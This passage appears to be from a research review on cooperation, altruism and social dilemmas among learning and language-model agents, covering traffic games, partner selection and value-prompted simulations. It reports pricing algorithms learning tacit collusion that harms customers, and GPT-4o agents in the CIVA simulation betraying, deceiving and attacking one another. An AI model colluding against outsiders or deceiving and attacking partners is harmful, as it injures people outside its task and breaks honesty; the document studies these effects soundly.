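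The weights are also hard to carry over from one setting to another. A β of 0.05 would achieve nothing in the public goods game with $a = 0.4$, where a player needs at least 0.6. It can work in a gridworld because the penalty applies at every step until the agent's running total fades. If the total keeps a share $f$ of its value from each step to the next, getting one apple ahead of everyone brings a total penalty of $0.05/(1-f)$, which is more than the apple was worth if $f$ is above 0.95. Making the running total fade faster therefore weakens the agent's guilt even if β stays the same.

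Envious agents preserved the apples in Harvest, but Hughes and colleagues report that the group lost huge amounts to fines. Each hit takes 51 points from the group, including the shooter's own loss, which is about as many as one spot in a dense patch produces in an entire episode. The group's collective return was still well above that of the selfish group. Learning agents find out about fines by incurring them, and they keep trying actions that lead to more, whereas in theory a credible threat never has to be used.

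Later experiments show that these findings don't always hold. In Willis and colleagues' 2025 study, small selfish groups kept the apples in Harvest from running out without envy, so whether a group needs an enforcer depends partly on its size. In Demir and colleagues' 2026 version of Harvest, envy failed outright because the low earners had no good way to reduce their penalty and stopped picking apples.

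### Selfish agents that choose their partners

A selfish agent may also cooperate because its partner's next move depends on its own. Fehr and Schmidt point out that in a Prisoner's Dilemma where players move one after the other, a selfish first player should cooperate if the second player has enough guilt to cooperate in return. Partner selection can produce a similar incentive in a population with no guilt or envy.

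In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Nicolas Anastassacos, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained selfish agents to choose partners and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with them. Tennant and colleagues later used the same payoffs and a later version of the partner-selection system. In a comparison condition, agents paired at random quickly learned to defect and never stopped. The agents that chose their partners were mostly cooperating after about 15,000 episodes, on average over 14 runs.

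The agents reached cooperation indirectly. At first they chose partners badly, so a record of cooperating brought no benefit and nearly all of them learned to defect. After about 2,500 episodes, they had become better at picking partners that had just cooperated, and they exploited those partners. For a while, partner selection made defection more profitable.

But it also meant cooperators played more games than anyone else, many of them against exploiters. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 and defecting against one earns 1, so agents learned to defect against partners that had defected in their previous game. Exploitation fell steeply from about episode 5,000. By episode 10,000, about 90 per cent of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game, and mutual cooperation had become the most common outcome. Most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move.

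Retaliating earns an agent a point here, so it doesn't require envy. But it puts the agent at a disadvantage later, because the next agent looking for a partner sees only that it has just defected and can't tell that it was responding to a defector. Agents that always cooperated avoided this disadvantage. While tit-for-tat was spreading, they earned more than the agents whose retaliation protected them, and inequality was at its highest. If too many agents switched to unconditional cooperation, exploiting them would become worthwhile again.

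The outcome depended on how often agents moved at random, which was 5 per cent of the time in the game and 10 per cent when choosing partners. With more random moves, the population passed through the stages faster but ended up cooperating less. With too few, it didn't reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. The agents also saw only one past move, so they had just four fixed strategies to choose from, including tit-for-tat, which might have been harder to learn with a longer record.

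When agents play only one round with each partner, a victim of defection usually has to rely on others to retaliate. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) keeps partners together for ten rounds, so the victim can retaliate itself. Its simulations can also be run with or without partner selection, which helps separate the effect of choosing a partner from the effect of playing the same one repeatedly.

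### Training agents to find out who is on their side

Selfish agents can also learn to cooperate by training in situations where they are not always selfish. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, divided agents into random groups at the start of each training episode, and members of a group shared rewards in random proportions. Each agent received only a noisy reading of who shared with whom, and the amount of noise varied by agent. Baker then tested the agents with no sharing and no noise, so each received only its own game reward and an accurate reading that no rewards were shared.

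The uncertainty gives agents a reason to watch each other. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its partner's reward counts towards its own, but the partner may know. If the partner cooperates, the two are more likely to be sharing rewards, so cooperating in return is probably the better choice. If the partner defects, they probably aren't sharing. An agent that has learned this rule will also respond to its partner's behaviour in the test.

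In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained only on their own reward learned to always defect. Baker's agents cooperated with each other and defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. When both agents received the same noisy reading in training, they went back to defecting. When their readings differed but were equally uncertain, they cooperated, but often even with the program that always defected. Agents trained with equal sharing and no uncertainty never learned to reciprocate.

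Some agents also learned to track reputations. Baker had three agents take turns playing while all of them watched. In one test, a trained agent sat out until the last round and then met a partner it had never played. It defected much more often if that partner had always defected against the other agent. In a harder test, an agent had to remember which of two others had cooperated with it. The agent's success varied between runs and depended on how often the agents had trained against older versions of themselves.

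Baker adds, without giving data, that reputation emerged much more reliably when agents could put negative weight on others' rewards during training. This is plausible, because keeping track of others matters more when some of them gain from harming you. It also suggests that giving agents hostile values during training could be useful even if they won't have those values later.

During the test, these agents are selfish only in the sense that they receive no one else's reward. They often received other agents' rewards in the training that produced their policies. Because the policies were fixed during the test, it doesn't show whether the agents would keep cooperating if they continued to learn from their own reward alone. In Harvest and Cleanup, random sharing in training was enough for Baker's method to reach collective returns comparable to those of earlier methods, and uncertainty made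 no difference.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Baker also tested whether agents would form teams. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents chooses another agent or sits out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 each. An agent whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the agent it chose gets 1. Selfishly trained agents formed no teams and earned nothing, while Baker's agents formed pairs that often lasted almost the whole episode. Since five agents can't all pair up, each stable set of teams leaves at least one out.

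Being left out has worse consequences in Oasis, a simulated physical world with three agents and enough food for only two. Agents lose health over time, regain it by eating, and can attack each other. An agent that dies loses 100 points and is out of play for 100 steps. Selfishly trained agents all fought each other, and the deaths were spread fairly evenly among them. With Baker's training, two agents often joined forces and kept the third away from the food. In some conditions, up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode fell on a single agent. There were fewer deaths overall and the average reward was higher, so this would count as an improvement if measured by average reward alone.

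The outsiders can also be people who aren't in the game. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market. Pricing is a social dilemma for two competing firms because each gains by undercutting the other, but both make more profit if neither does. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, given both firms' prices from the previous period. It learned only from its own firm's profit and could not communicate with its rival.

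The algorithms learned to keep prices high. On a scale where 0 is the profit under normal competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly, pairs of firms reached between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the learning settings. At the settings studied most closely, profits averaged 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the algorithms might have failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its own price in the next period. For example, when each unit cost 1 to produce, it went from a starting price of 1.78 to about 1.54. Both then returned gradually to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and typically reduced the discounted profits of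 the firm that made it by 3 to 4 per cent.

Two further tests support this explanation. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which can't punish, priced close to the competitive level. Algorithms that gave little weight to future profits did roughly the same, since the threat of punishment has little effect on them.

This punishment doesn't require envy either. The researchers compared each algorithm's choices with the best possible responses to its rival, including after price combinations that rarely occurred. On average, the choices earned less than 2 per cent below the maximum profit. Punishing was therefore close to the most profitable choice for a selfish firm, given how its rival would behave afterwards. The opening example has no later rounds, so only an envious victim would accept a lower payoff to punish.

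The return to high prices probably also matters for learning. If the algorithms had punished every price cut permanently, the first random experiment would have left them stuck in a price war. Instead, they learned to resume cooperation, which would be desirable in agents sharing a fishery, though a competition authority would object to it in firms.

Calvano and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept. With settings in the middle of the range they tested, the algorithms needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. Real markets also change while firms are learning. When the researchers made demand vary at random, the firms' profit gain fell only from 0.85 to between 0.70 and 0.80.

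The usual measures for a group of agents would not include the harm to customers, who pay for the firms' profits but are not agents in the game. The two firms have a high collective return and, if they are alike, often share it fairly evenly. Making the algorithms less selfish towards each other wouldn't help the customers. If each algorithm valued the other's profit as much as its own, both would aim for the monopoly price from the start.

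## Can more altruism leave a group worse off?

The pricing algorithms' customers lose out because no agent in the game takes their losses into account. But altruism can also hurt a group even when the altruists give full weight to every member's losses. Many of the proofs of this come from traffic research.

### Three roads

Two groups of 1,000 drivers, A and B, travel from the same suburb to the same city. A narrow road takes one hour for every thousand drivers on it. A bypass always takes one hour, but only group B may use it. A slow road always takes 1.9 hours. This example adapts a network from Hill and Brown's *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024), where the slow road takes 2 hours.

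If everyone is selfish, group A takes the narrow road, group B takes the bypass, and every trip lasts an hour. If group A becomes altruistic, its drivers also count the delay they cause others. A driver on the narrow road spends an hour and delays a thousand drivers by a thousandth of an hour each, for a total of two hours. The slow road counts as only 1.9 hours, so altruists start switching to it. As soon as the narrow road becomes faster than the bypass, drivers from group B take their place.

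| Group A | Narrow road | Bypass | Slow road | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | A, 1 hour each | B, 1 hour each | Empty | 2,000 |
| Altruistic | B, 1 hour each | Empty | A, 1.9 hours each | 2,900 |

Nobody gains from the altruists' sacrifice, since group B's trips still take an hour. Each altruist was right that leaving would help the others if they kept to their routes, but the others changed routes. This outcome is the only equilibrium when the slow road takes 1.9 hours. When it takes 2 hours, as in Hill and Brown, the altruists are indifferent between their two roads, so there is also an equilibrium in which they do no harm.

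Researchers measure such losses with the price of anarchy, which here is the total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. The calculation uses actual travel time and leaves out the altruists' concern for others. The lowest possible total is just under 2,000 hours, so making group A altruistic raises the price of anarchy from about 1.00 to 1.45.

### How much harm is possible

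Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, worked out the most harm that a share $a$ of altruists can do in a population of otherwise selfish drivers. "Nonatomic" means that each driver is too small to affect traffic alone. The result covers series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delays are polynomials of degree at most $p$ in the amount of traffic, then in the worst case

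$$\frac{\text{total travel time with altruists}}{\text{total travel time if all were selfish}} = 1 + p\,\min(a,\,1-a)$$

The harm is greatest when half the drivers are altruists. In the three-road example, the harm requires altruists to take the detour and selfish drivers to fill the gap they leave, so the size of the smaller group limits the damage.

With straight-line delays ($p = 1$), the peak is 1.5. A fully selfish population on such roads never takes more than 4/3 of the lowest possible time, so the worst case is worse with altruists whenever they make up between one third and two thirds of drivers. Brown's title refers to this result. The comparison is between worst cases from different networks and doesn't mean that a typical city would do better without altruists. In Hill and Brown's version of the three-road network, selfish drivers already achieve the lowest possible total time.

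Altruism can do more harm when delays rise more steeply with traffic. Traffic models commonly use a formula with a fourth power, for which Brown's bound is 3, but this is far too high for roads that never exceed their capacity. With the formula's usual settings, the total delay a driver causes others on a road at capacity is about half the driver's own travel time. Brown's more general bound then limits the increase to about 26 per cent.

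### Networks where altruists do no harm

Hill and Brown proved that adding altruists never increases total travel time on a series-parallel network if every driver may use every route and no combination of connected roads is off limits. The three-road example breaks the first condition. If group A could use the bypass, its altruists would prefer it to the slow road, and the total would stay at 2,000 hours. Another of their examples, with five roads, breaks the second condition because drivers can't combine two of the roads into a route. Making half of the drivers altruistic in that example raises the total from 4 to 5.

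In networks that aren't series-parallel, more altruism can increase total travel time even without restrictions. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, 2026) adds a direct road to Braess's network, a classic example in which opening a road can slow everyone down. At one setting of the direct road's travel time, the total rose with the share of altruistic traffic until that share reached about 5 per cent.

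The travel times they list for each road show why. Selfish trips take about 13.9, while the direct road takes 18.3 when empty. An altruist expects that taking the direct road will lower the total travel time by about 0.5. But after the selfish drivers change routes, the altruist's trip is 4.41 longer and the others save only 4.38 combined. The total rises by at most about 0.1 per cent, so this shows that altruism can do harm but not that the harm is large. With the direct road's original travel times, adding altruists lowered the total overall.

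Yi and Wei also found that altruists make no difference if all routes take equally long when empty, because both types of driver then rank the routes in the same way. A central controller that routed all the altruists wouldn't necessarily do better, because in their model it also treats the selfish drivers' routes as fixed.

The mixture of values matters too. Milchtaich (2021) showed in *Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* that more altruism never makes the equilibrium worse when all drivers are equally altruistic and each has a negligible effect on traffic.

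### When one agent's move affects everyone

Even when all agents are equally altruistic, their altruism can do harm if each agent is large enough to affect the others. Suppose ten firms use an old server that costs 15, a new server costs 1, and the firms using a server split its cost equally. A selfish firm pays 1.5 for the old server and would pay 1 to use the new one alone, so it switches. The other firms follow, and the group's total cost falls from 15 to 1.

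Now suppose each firm gives half its weight to its own bill and half to the group's. Its weighted cost is $0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5 \times 15 = 8.25$ if it stays and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 16 = 8.5$ if it switches alone, because the group would then be paying for two servers. So every firm stays, and the group keeps paying 15.

Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014) used this kind of weighting in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, with $\alpha$ as the weight on the group's cost. They explain that an altruist accepts more situations as stable because it also counts how its move affects others. The table gives upper limits on the price of anarchy when all agents have the same $\alpha$.

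| Game | Limit | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, large drivers, straight-line delays | $(5+4\alpha)/(2+\alpha)$ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Traffic, tiny drivers, straight-line delays | $4/(3+2\alpha-\alpha^2)$ | 1.33 | 1.07 | 1 |
| Sharing costs among $n$ agents | $n/(1-\alpha)$ | $n$ | $2n$ | No limit |

Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors derived the first of these limits in 2010, and Chen and colleagues extended it to agents with different levels of altruism. Chen and colleagues also found that altruism can help even among large agents. When each agent picks one machine from a set open to all, and delays increase linearly with load, the limit falls from 4/3 to 1 as the share of complete altruists rises from zero to one.

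A higher price of anarchy means only that the worst equilibrium can be worse. Chen and colleagues also derived limits on how bad the best equilibrium can be, and these tighten as altruism increases. For large drivers, the limit falls from 2 to 1 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1.

### A dilemma that altruists make worse

In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) extended the question from traffic to large populations in which agents meet at random and choose between two actions. They proved that adding altruists can reduce the average payoff only if that average is a convex function of the share of agents who cooperate. This means that a mixed population earns less than the weighted average of what it would earn if everyone cooperated and if no one did.

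In their example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 22. Mutual cooperation therefore earns each agent only 1 more than mutual defection, while a mismatched pair gets 23 in total, compared with at least 40 for a matched pair. Selfish agents always defect and earn 20 each.

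When an altruist cooperates, the pair's total rises by 19 if its partner also cooperates and falls by 17 if its partner defects. Cooperating therefore helps on average only if more than 17/36 of the population, about 47 per cent, cooperate. At that rate, altruists are indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and the average payoff is at its lowest, about 16. This is the 20 per cent loss that Hill and colleagues report. The balance looks fragile, because any small change in the cooperation rate gives altruists a reason to push it further in the same direction.

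But some of the harm is stable. If 60 per cent of the agents are altruists and all the altruists cooperate, none of them should defect alone, because that would lower the total payoff. The average payoff is then 16.28, below the 20 that a fully selfish population earns. To bring the average back to 20, the altruists would have to stop cooperating at the same time.

### Threats that altruists don't carry out

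In the earlier punishment example, a pure altruist had no reason to retaliate against an agent that took its points. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that this can damage long relationships. Relatives who care about each other may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal, which makes agreements hard to enforce. They may also act wastefully to avoid being exploited later, as when a parent who expects to be asked for money spends it first.

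An example shows how caring can leave both sides worse off. In each round, two agents can do each other a small or a large favour. A small favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, while a large one lowers the giver's by 6 and raises the partner's by 10. After each round there is a 2/3 chance of another, so the agents can expect two more on average. Selfish agents can keep up the large favours by threatening to end all favours for good. An agent that stops saves 6 now but loses a net 4 in each of the two expected rounds, or 8 in total.

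If each agent also counts 0.3 of its partner's payoff, the giver of a small favour loses 1 point but values the partner's gain at 1.2. Both agents would therefore do small favours anyway, so neither can credibly threaten to stop. Replacing a large favour with a small one now gains an agent 3.2 points, after subtracting 0.3 times the partner's loss of 6. The agent's future loss is only 2.6, because both would go on doing small favours. Since the gain is larger than the loss, the large favours stop, and each agent gets 3 points per round instead of 4.

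| Weight on partner's payoff | Favours without a threat | Gain from breaking the agreement | Expected future loss | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6.0 | 8.0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | None | 4.0 | 9.6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | Small | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3 |
| 0.4 | Small | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.9 | Large | None | – | 4 |

Once the weight reaches 0.375, the direct benefit of altruism outweighs the weaker threat, because breaking the agreement then hurts the partner too much to be worthwhile. At weights of 5/6 or more, the agents need no threat to cooperate. Altruism doesn't have this drawback in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the beginning, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, because mutual defection remains a credible threat up to the weight at which cooperation no longer needs one.

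The pair with a weight of 0.3 could also keep exchanging large favours by using a subtler punishment. After a lapse, both agents would withhold all favours for one round and then start again. If either gave a favour during that round, they would repeat the punishment. This works with these numbers, but both agents have to withhold favours they would like to give.

### How much altruism a good outcome needs

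In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), Krzysztof Apt and Guido Schäfer asked how much agents must care about the group before an outcome that is best for the group becomes an equilibrium. They added a share of the group's total payoff to each agent's own payoff, and defined the game's selfishness level as the smallest share that makes such an outcome an equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma introduced earlier, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting, while the two agents' total is 6 if it cooperates and 4 if it defects. If we add a share $\lambda$ of the total to the agent's payoff, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when $3 + 6\lambda \ge 4 + 4\lambda$, so the selfishness level is 1/2. Dividing the defector's gain of 1 by the group's loss of 2 gives the same answer. In larger games, the deviation with the highest ratio of gain to loss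 sets the level.

The selfishness level is always finite in ordinal potential games, where agents that change strategy one at a time, each to improve its own payoff, eventually settle. It can be infinite in other games, such as matching pennies, where one player wins exactly what the other loses. The total payoff is therefore always zero, and adding a share of it to each player's payoff changes nothing.

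A low selfishness level doesn't guarantee a good result. In the server example the level is zero, because once all ten firms use the new server, none wants to leave, but altruistic firms that start on the old server stay there. Apt and Schäfer show that their measure is unrelated to the price of anarchy.

The thresholds that Willis and colleagues found in Harvest and Cleanup are estimates of a similar measure, the self-interest level, which is the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the group still resolves its dilemma. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma it is 3/4. If an agent gives the rest to its partner, defecting on a cooperator brings it $4 \times 3/4 = 3$, the same as cooperating. This share is hard to calculate in a game with many states and long episodes, so Willis and colleagues estimate it by training agents. Their estimates therefore also reflect how hard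 it is for learners to find a cooperative policy, and an equilibrium that no training run reaches would not count.

### Do learners reach these equilibria?

Altruism may leave a group without a stable outcome. In *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, Hoefer and Skopalik found that when drivers are large enough to affect traffic individually and some are altruistic, there is often no equilibrium in which each driver keeps to one route. If delays rise linearly with traffic, however, the game remains a potential game, so drivers who switch one at a time to routes they prefer will eventually settle.

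Some limits apply even if agents never settle. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011) showed in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, an earlier version of their work, that their main limits also cover repeated play by agents that do at least as well, on average, as they would have with any single fixed action. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't guarantee this when several agents learn at once. But the benefit of altruism in choosing machines does depend on agents settling. If they keep choosing at random, the price of anarchy can be close to 2 however altruistic they are.

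Exploration can move a group out of a bad equilibrium. In the server example, once one altruistic firm tries the new server by accident, the group is already paying for both. A second firm can then join at no extra cost to the group and lower its own bill. If it does so before the first firm goes back, the others have reason to follow. More generally, Milchtaich shows that when all agents are equally altruistic, gradually increasing their altruism makes the outcome worse only if the equilibrium is unstable. Learners are unlikely to stay at such an equilibrium, which is a reason for optimism, but his analysis doesn't cover agents with different levels of altruism.

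In mixed populations, the result may depend on who learns first. Suppose 60 per cent of agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma are altruists, and everyone starts by cooperating half the time. If the selfish agents learn to defect first, cooperation falls to 30 per cent. The altruists then have reason to defect too, and everyone ends up with 20. If the altruists learn first, they keep cooperating and the final average is 16.28.

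Learners would probably reach the bad equilibrium in the three-road example. An altruist that leaves the narrow road sees the other drivers' trips get shorter that day. Selfish drivers then take its place over the following days, when it is harder to trace the effect back to the altruist's choice. An altruist that learned from results over several weeks might discover that its detour helps nobody.

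The experiments so far test only parts of this. Yi and Wei computed their equilibria by solving for the selfish and altruistic drivers in turn until the routes stopped changing, which they did at every share of altruists tried. This resembles two groups adapting to each other, but no driver learned by trial and error. Willis and colleagues trained learners, but all the agents in a group kept the same share of their reward, so the results don't show what happens when only some are altruistic. In McKee and colleagues' Cleanup experiment, uniform altruists collected less than mixed populations with a mean angle of 75° but far more than selfish agents, so any harm from more altruism in that game came only near the altruistic extreme.

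## Do mixed populations of language-model agents behave the same way?

A language-model agent usually gets its values from a few sentences in its prompt, the text it reads before responding, whereas a learning agent gets them from a reward formula. A researcher might write that the agent cares about the people close to it, but the model may not act that way, and it usually receives no numerical reward that would correct it.

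Most of these agents also don't learn the way a Q-learner does. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed throughout the experiment. An agent's behaviour changes because the program adds messages from other agents and summaries of recent events to its prompt. One report of an attack can alter what an agent does the next day, but whatever drops out of its memory no longer affects it.

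A language-model agent also has tendencies that don't come from its value prompt, so an agent without a value prompt is not a neutral baseline. A Q-learner can start with a table of zeros, but a commercial language model has already learned from a great deal of text about fairness and betrayal, and its developer has trained it to be helpful.

### Twenty-five residents and three factories

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, built a simulated community called CIVA to find out which values matter most to a group's survival. It starts with 25 residents, all running on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Each day, every resident can commit to one of three factories. A factory with capacity $C$ and $n$ workers produces

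$$R = \frac{C}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

and its workers share the output equally. Residents start with 7 to 9 units and use up about 1 per day. The program removes anyone who runs out.

Zhang and colleagues chose this curve so that workers would need to gather in large enough numbers without overcrowding a factory. Total output does rise fastest at around six workers, but each worker's share falls with each added worker. A factory with a capacity of 10 would give a lone worker 1.8 units, two workers 1.2 each and six workers 0.8 each, less than they need.

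The three factories have a combined capacity of 25. If it were split equally, they could support only five or six residents on wages, while a single factory with all of it could support about 25. The actual capacities are unequal, so the number they can support is probably between those two figures. Residents can merge factories if enough workers contribute, so their willingness to reorganise may matter as much to survival as their kindness.

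The agents can also give resources away, spend them to create a new resident, or attack. An attack succeeds half the time against someone with equal resources and 88 per cent of the time against someone with 2 units less. A successful attack gives the attacker everything the victim has and permanently removes the victim. A failed attack has no effect. Because attackers lose nothing by trying, and removing a colleague raises the wages of everyone left in the factory, little besides the agents' values discourages attacks.

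The values are the ten in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. For each, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write one prompt to strengthen it and one to "remove" it by instructing the agent to reject it. Agents with benevolence removed are told to pursue their own advantage and disregard others' well-being, and agents with power removed are told to value equality and avoid hierarchy.

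The main measure is the average population over a run divided by the starting population. When every agent had the same prompt, removing benevolence or security quickly led to collapse, and strengthening power or stimulation kept the population low. Removing tradition produced a brief boom before the population settled. Changing conformity made almost no difference.

### How many agents have to change?

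To study mixed populations, Zhang and colleagues gave a prompt to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the agents and left the rest without one. They tested prompts for benevolence, tradition and power in smaller communities of 15 agents, with three runs at each level.

The main text reports that some changes were abrupt, occurring near 25 per cent when agents lost benevolence and near 75 per cent when they gained a stronger desire for power. The appendix describes the same experiments somewhat differently, with jumps near 50 per cent for benevolence and tradition. For power, it reports that the population measure approached zero at around 50 per cent, although the breakpoints were often closer to 75.

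The design can't show exactly where the jumps occur, because the tested prevalence levels are 25 percentage points apart. The number of changed agents may also vary between runs at the same level, because the paper defines prevalence as the probability that an agent gets the prompt. If the program draws each agent's prompt independently, a community of 15 at 25 per cent will contain between two and five changed agents about three quarters of the time. With three runs, a single unusual draw could move the apparent jump.

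The jumps resemble those in Granovetter's threshold model, but they don't necessarily come from a defection cascade. A few aggressive agents can shrink the population by killing others, even if the unchanged agents cooperate as much as before.

The population measure was nearly twice as high when all agents had the prompt strengthening benevolence as when 75 per cent did. This is hard to explain, because the prompt barely changed the agents' stated values. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, GPT-4o averaged 5.48 for benevolence without any prompt, 5.93 with this one and 1.21 with a prompt to reject benevolence. Either the prompt changes behaviour in ways the questionnaire doesn't measure, or three runs weren't enough for a reliable average.

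### How many residents can a community lose?

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how close each community was to collapse. They started communities at sizes from 3 to 33 and calculated how the population tended to change from each size it reached. The expected change was zero at two sizes. The population tends to return to the larger size after a small disturbance, but it tends to keep shrinking if it falls below the smaller one.

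The difference between the two sizes is roughly the number of residents a community can lose before it stops recovering. In these experiments, half the agents had the changed value.

| Change to half the agents | Distance between the two sizes | Day-to-day correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Benevolence removed | 5.4 | 0.993 |
| Power removed | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Tradition removed | 21.4 | 0.958 |

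The last column gives a second measure of fragility, the correlation between a community's deviation from its average population on one day and its deviation on the next. The correlation is higher when a community recovers slowly, and theory predicts that recovery slows as a system approaches a tipping point. The two measures rank the four conditions in the same order, but they come from the same runs, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

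Removing power made the community more fragile, although strengthening it also did harm. In the logs that Zhang and colleagues present, agents told to reject power enforced equality so strictly that they had little incentive to expand, and the population kept declining. Removing power also correlated with less betrayal (−0.87) and less deception (−0.97), so the change would have looked like a success if judged only by how the agents treated each other.

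Strengthening tradition was similarly associated with more cooperation (a correlation of 0.93) and a more equal distribution of resources, but a slightly lower population. In the logs, traditional agents appeared to keep to their existing partners and to be slow to accept newcomers. In a world where survival may depend on merging factories, reluctance to change could be harmful even among agents that cooperate well.

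Some of the other correlations are odd. Benevolence went with more sycophancy (0.79). Strengthened power went with more betrayal and deception (both 0.87), but also with more cooperation (0.67), possibly because agents seeking power form alliances. In one log, a resident invited another to join an attack on a third, then attacked the resident it had invited.

Output per resident also rose with power and fell slightly with benevolence, from 1.3 to 1.2. At least part of this pattern probably has nothing to do with how hard residents work. Each worker's share falls as a factory fills up, so output per resident can rise simply because some residents have died.

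GPT-5 labelled the behaviours in the logs. The researchers checked 30 of the extracts by hand and found no errors, but they warn that the labelling model and the agents may share biases. They also warn that a prompt can't change one value without affecting others, and that CIVA's scarcity makes benevolence more important than it might be elsewhere. The general patterns reappeared with a Mistral model, and the effect of benevolence also appeared in communities of 100. But the exact tipping points depend on the model, so the figures of 25 and 75 per cent may not apply to others.

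### Did the agents adopt the values they were given?

An experiment on prevalence assumes that agents told to hold a value act on it. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested this assumption with about 1,200 agents based on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. Each agent got a biography, a communication style and a position on two scales. One scale runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values.

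Each agent then had about six conversations on subjects such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After each conversation, a separate model judged which values the agent had expressed. The table uses the stricter of two standards, which requires an agent to lean clearly towards its assigned side.

| Model | Expressed its assigned values at first | The same, without biographical details | Changed later |
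|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 71% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 68.3% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 39% | 6.4% |

More than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values in their first two conversations. Few changed afterwards, but the study's definition of change lowers this number because it compares the first two conversations with the agent's whole history, which includes those two. An agent that changed its position in its last conversation could still count as stable.

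Details about age, religion and employment seem to interfere with the assigned values, since two of the models did much better without those details, though this comparison used only 82 agents. A persuasive communication style also raised the odds of failure by a factor of three to five. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade triggers a general style of arguing that displaces the agent's values.

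The errors didn't cancel out, so the final population had a different mix of values from the one assigned. Agents with moderate positions on both scales made up 19.8 per cent of the assigned population, but only 13.0 per cent of the final one with GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent with Gemma. The share with traditional and survival values rose from 10.3 per cent to 18.4 per cent with GPT-4o and 39.2 per cent with Gemma.

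This matters a great deal for tipping points. Suppose 70 per cent of agents given a value prompt adopt the value (about GPT-4o's rate without biographies), and 10 per cent of agents without the prompt also express it. The prevalence levels in an experiment like CIVA would then shift as follows.

| Assigned prevalence | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual prevalence | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% |

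A jump that seemed to occur at 75 per cent would really occur at 55 per cent, and the experiment would never have tested a uniform population.

CIVA is probably less exposed to this problem than most simulations, because its prompts contain no biographies and each one pushes a single value to an extreme. Agents' questionnaire scores and behaviour both changed a lot when they were prompted to reject a value. But a questionnaire measures the values an agent reports when asked, and the agents in Atif and colleagues' study failed when they had to express their values in conversation. CIVA's overall comparisons therefore seem more reliable than its exact percentages.

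### Agents from different cultures, running on one model

A population of agents may be less varied than it looks, even if each agent roughly fits its description. In *Beyond Alignment*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told agents that they came from particular countries and asked them 223 questions from the World Values Survey. They measured a group's diversity as the average distance between its members' answers, from 0 (all identical) to 100 (as far apart as the scales allow).

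The main test used five agents, from Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. The most common human answers in those countries gave a diversity score of 44.07. All 18 language models scored lower, from 20.44 up to 36.12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 25.06, slightly below GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

Some of the measured diversity was also noise, since random variation in the models' answers alone produced scores between about 7 and 15. The human comparison is inexact too, because it matches one sampled answer from a model against the most common answer in a country.

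Using different models for different agents helped only a little. Xu and colleagues calculated the scores for all 1.89 million ways of assigning the 18 models to the five cultures, and the best combination scored 1.65 points higher than the best single model. They also varied the countries and the number of agents, using up to 19 cultures. The gap remained for every choice of countries and widened as the groups grew.

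Diversity fell further when agents saw each other's answers before giving their own. One round lowered the diversity score by an average of 1.27 points, and later rounds did not restore it. This loss is small compared with the original gap, so most of the shortfall existed before the agents interacted.

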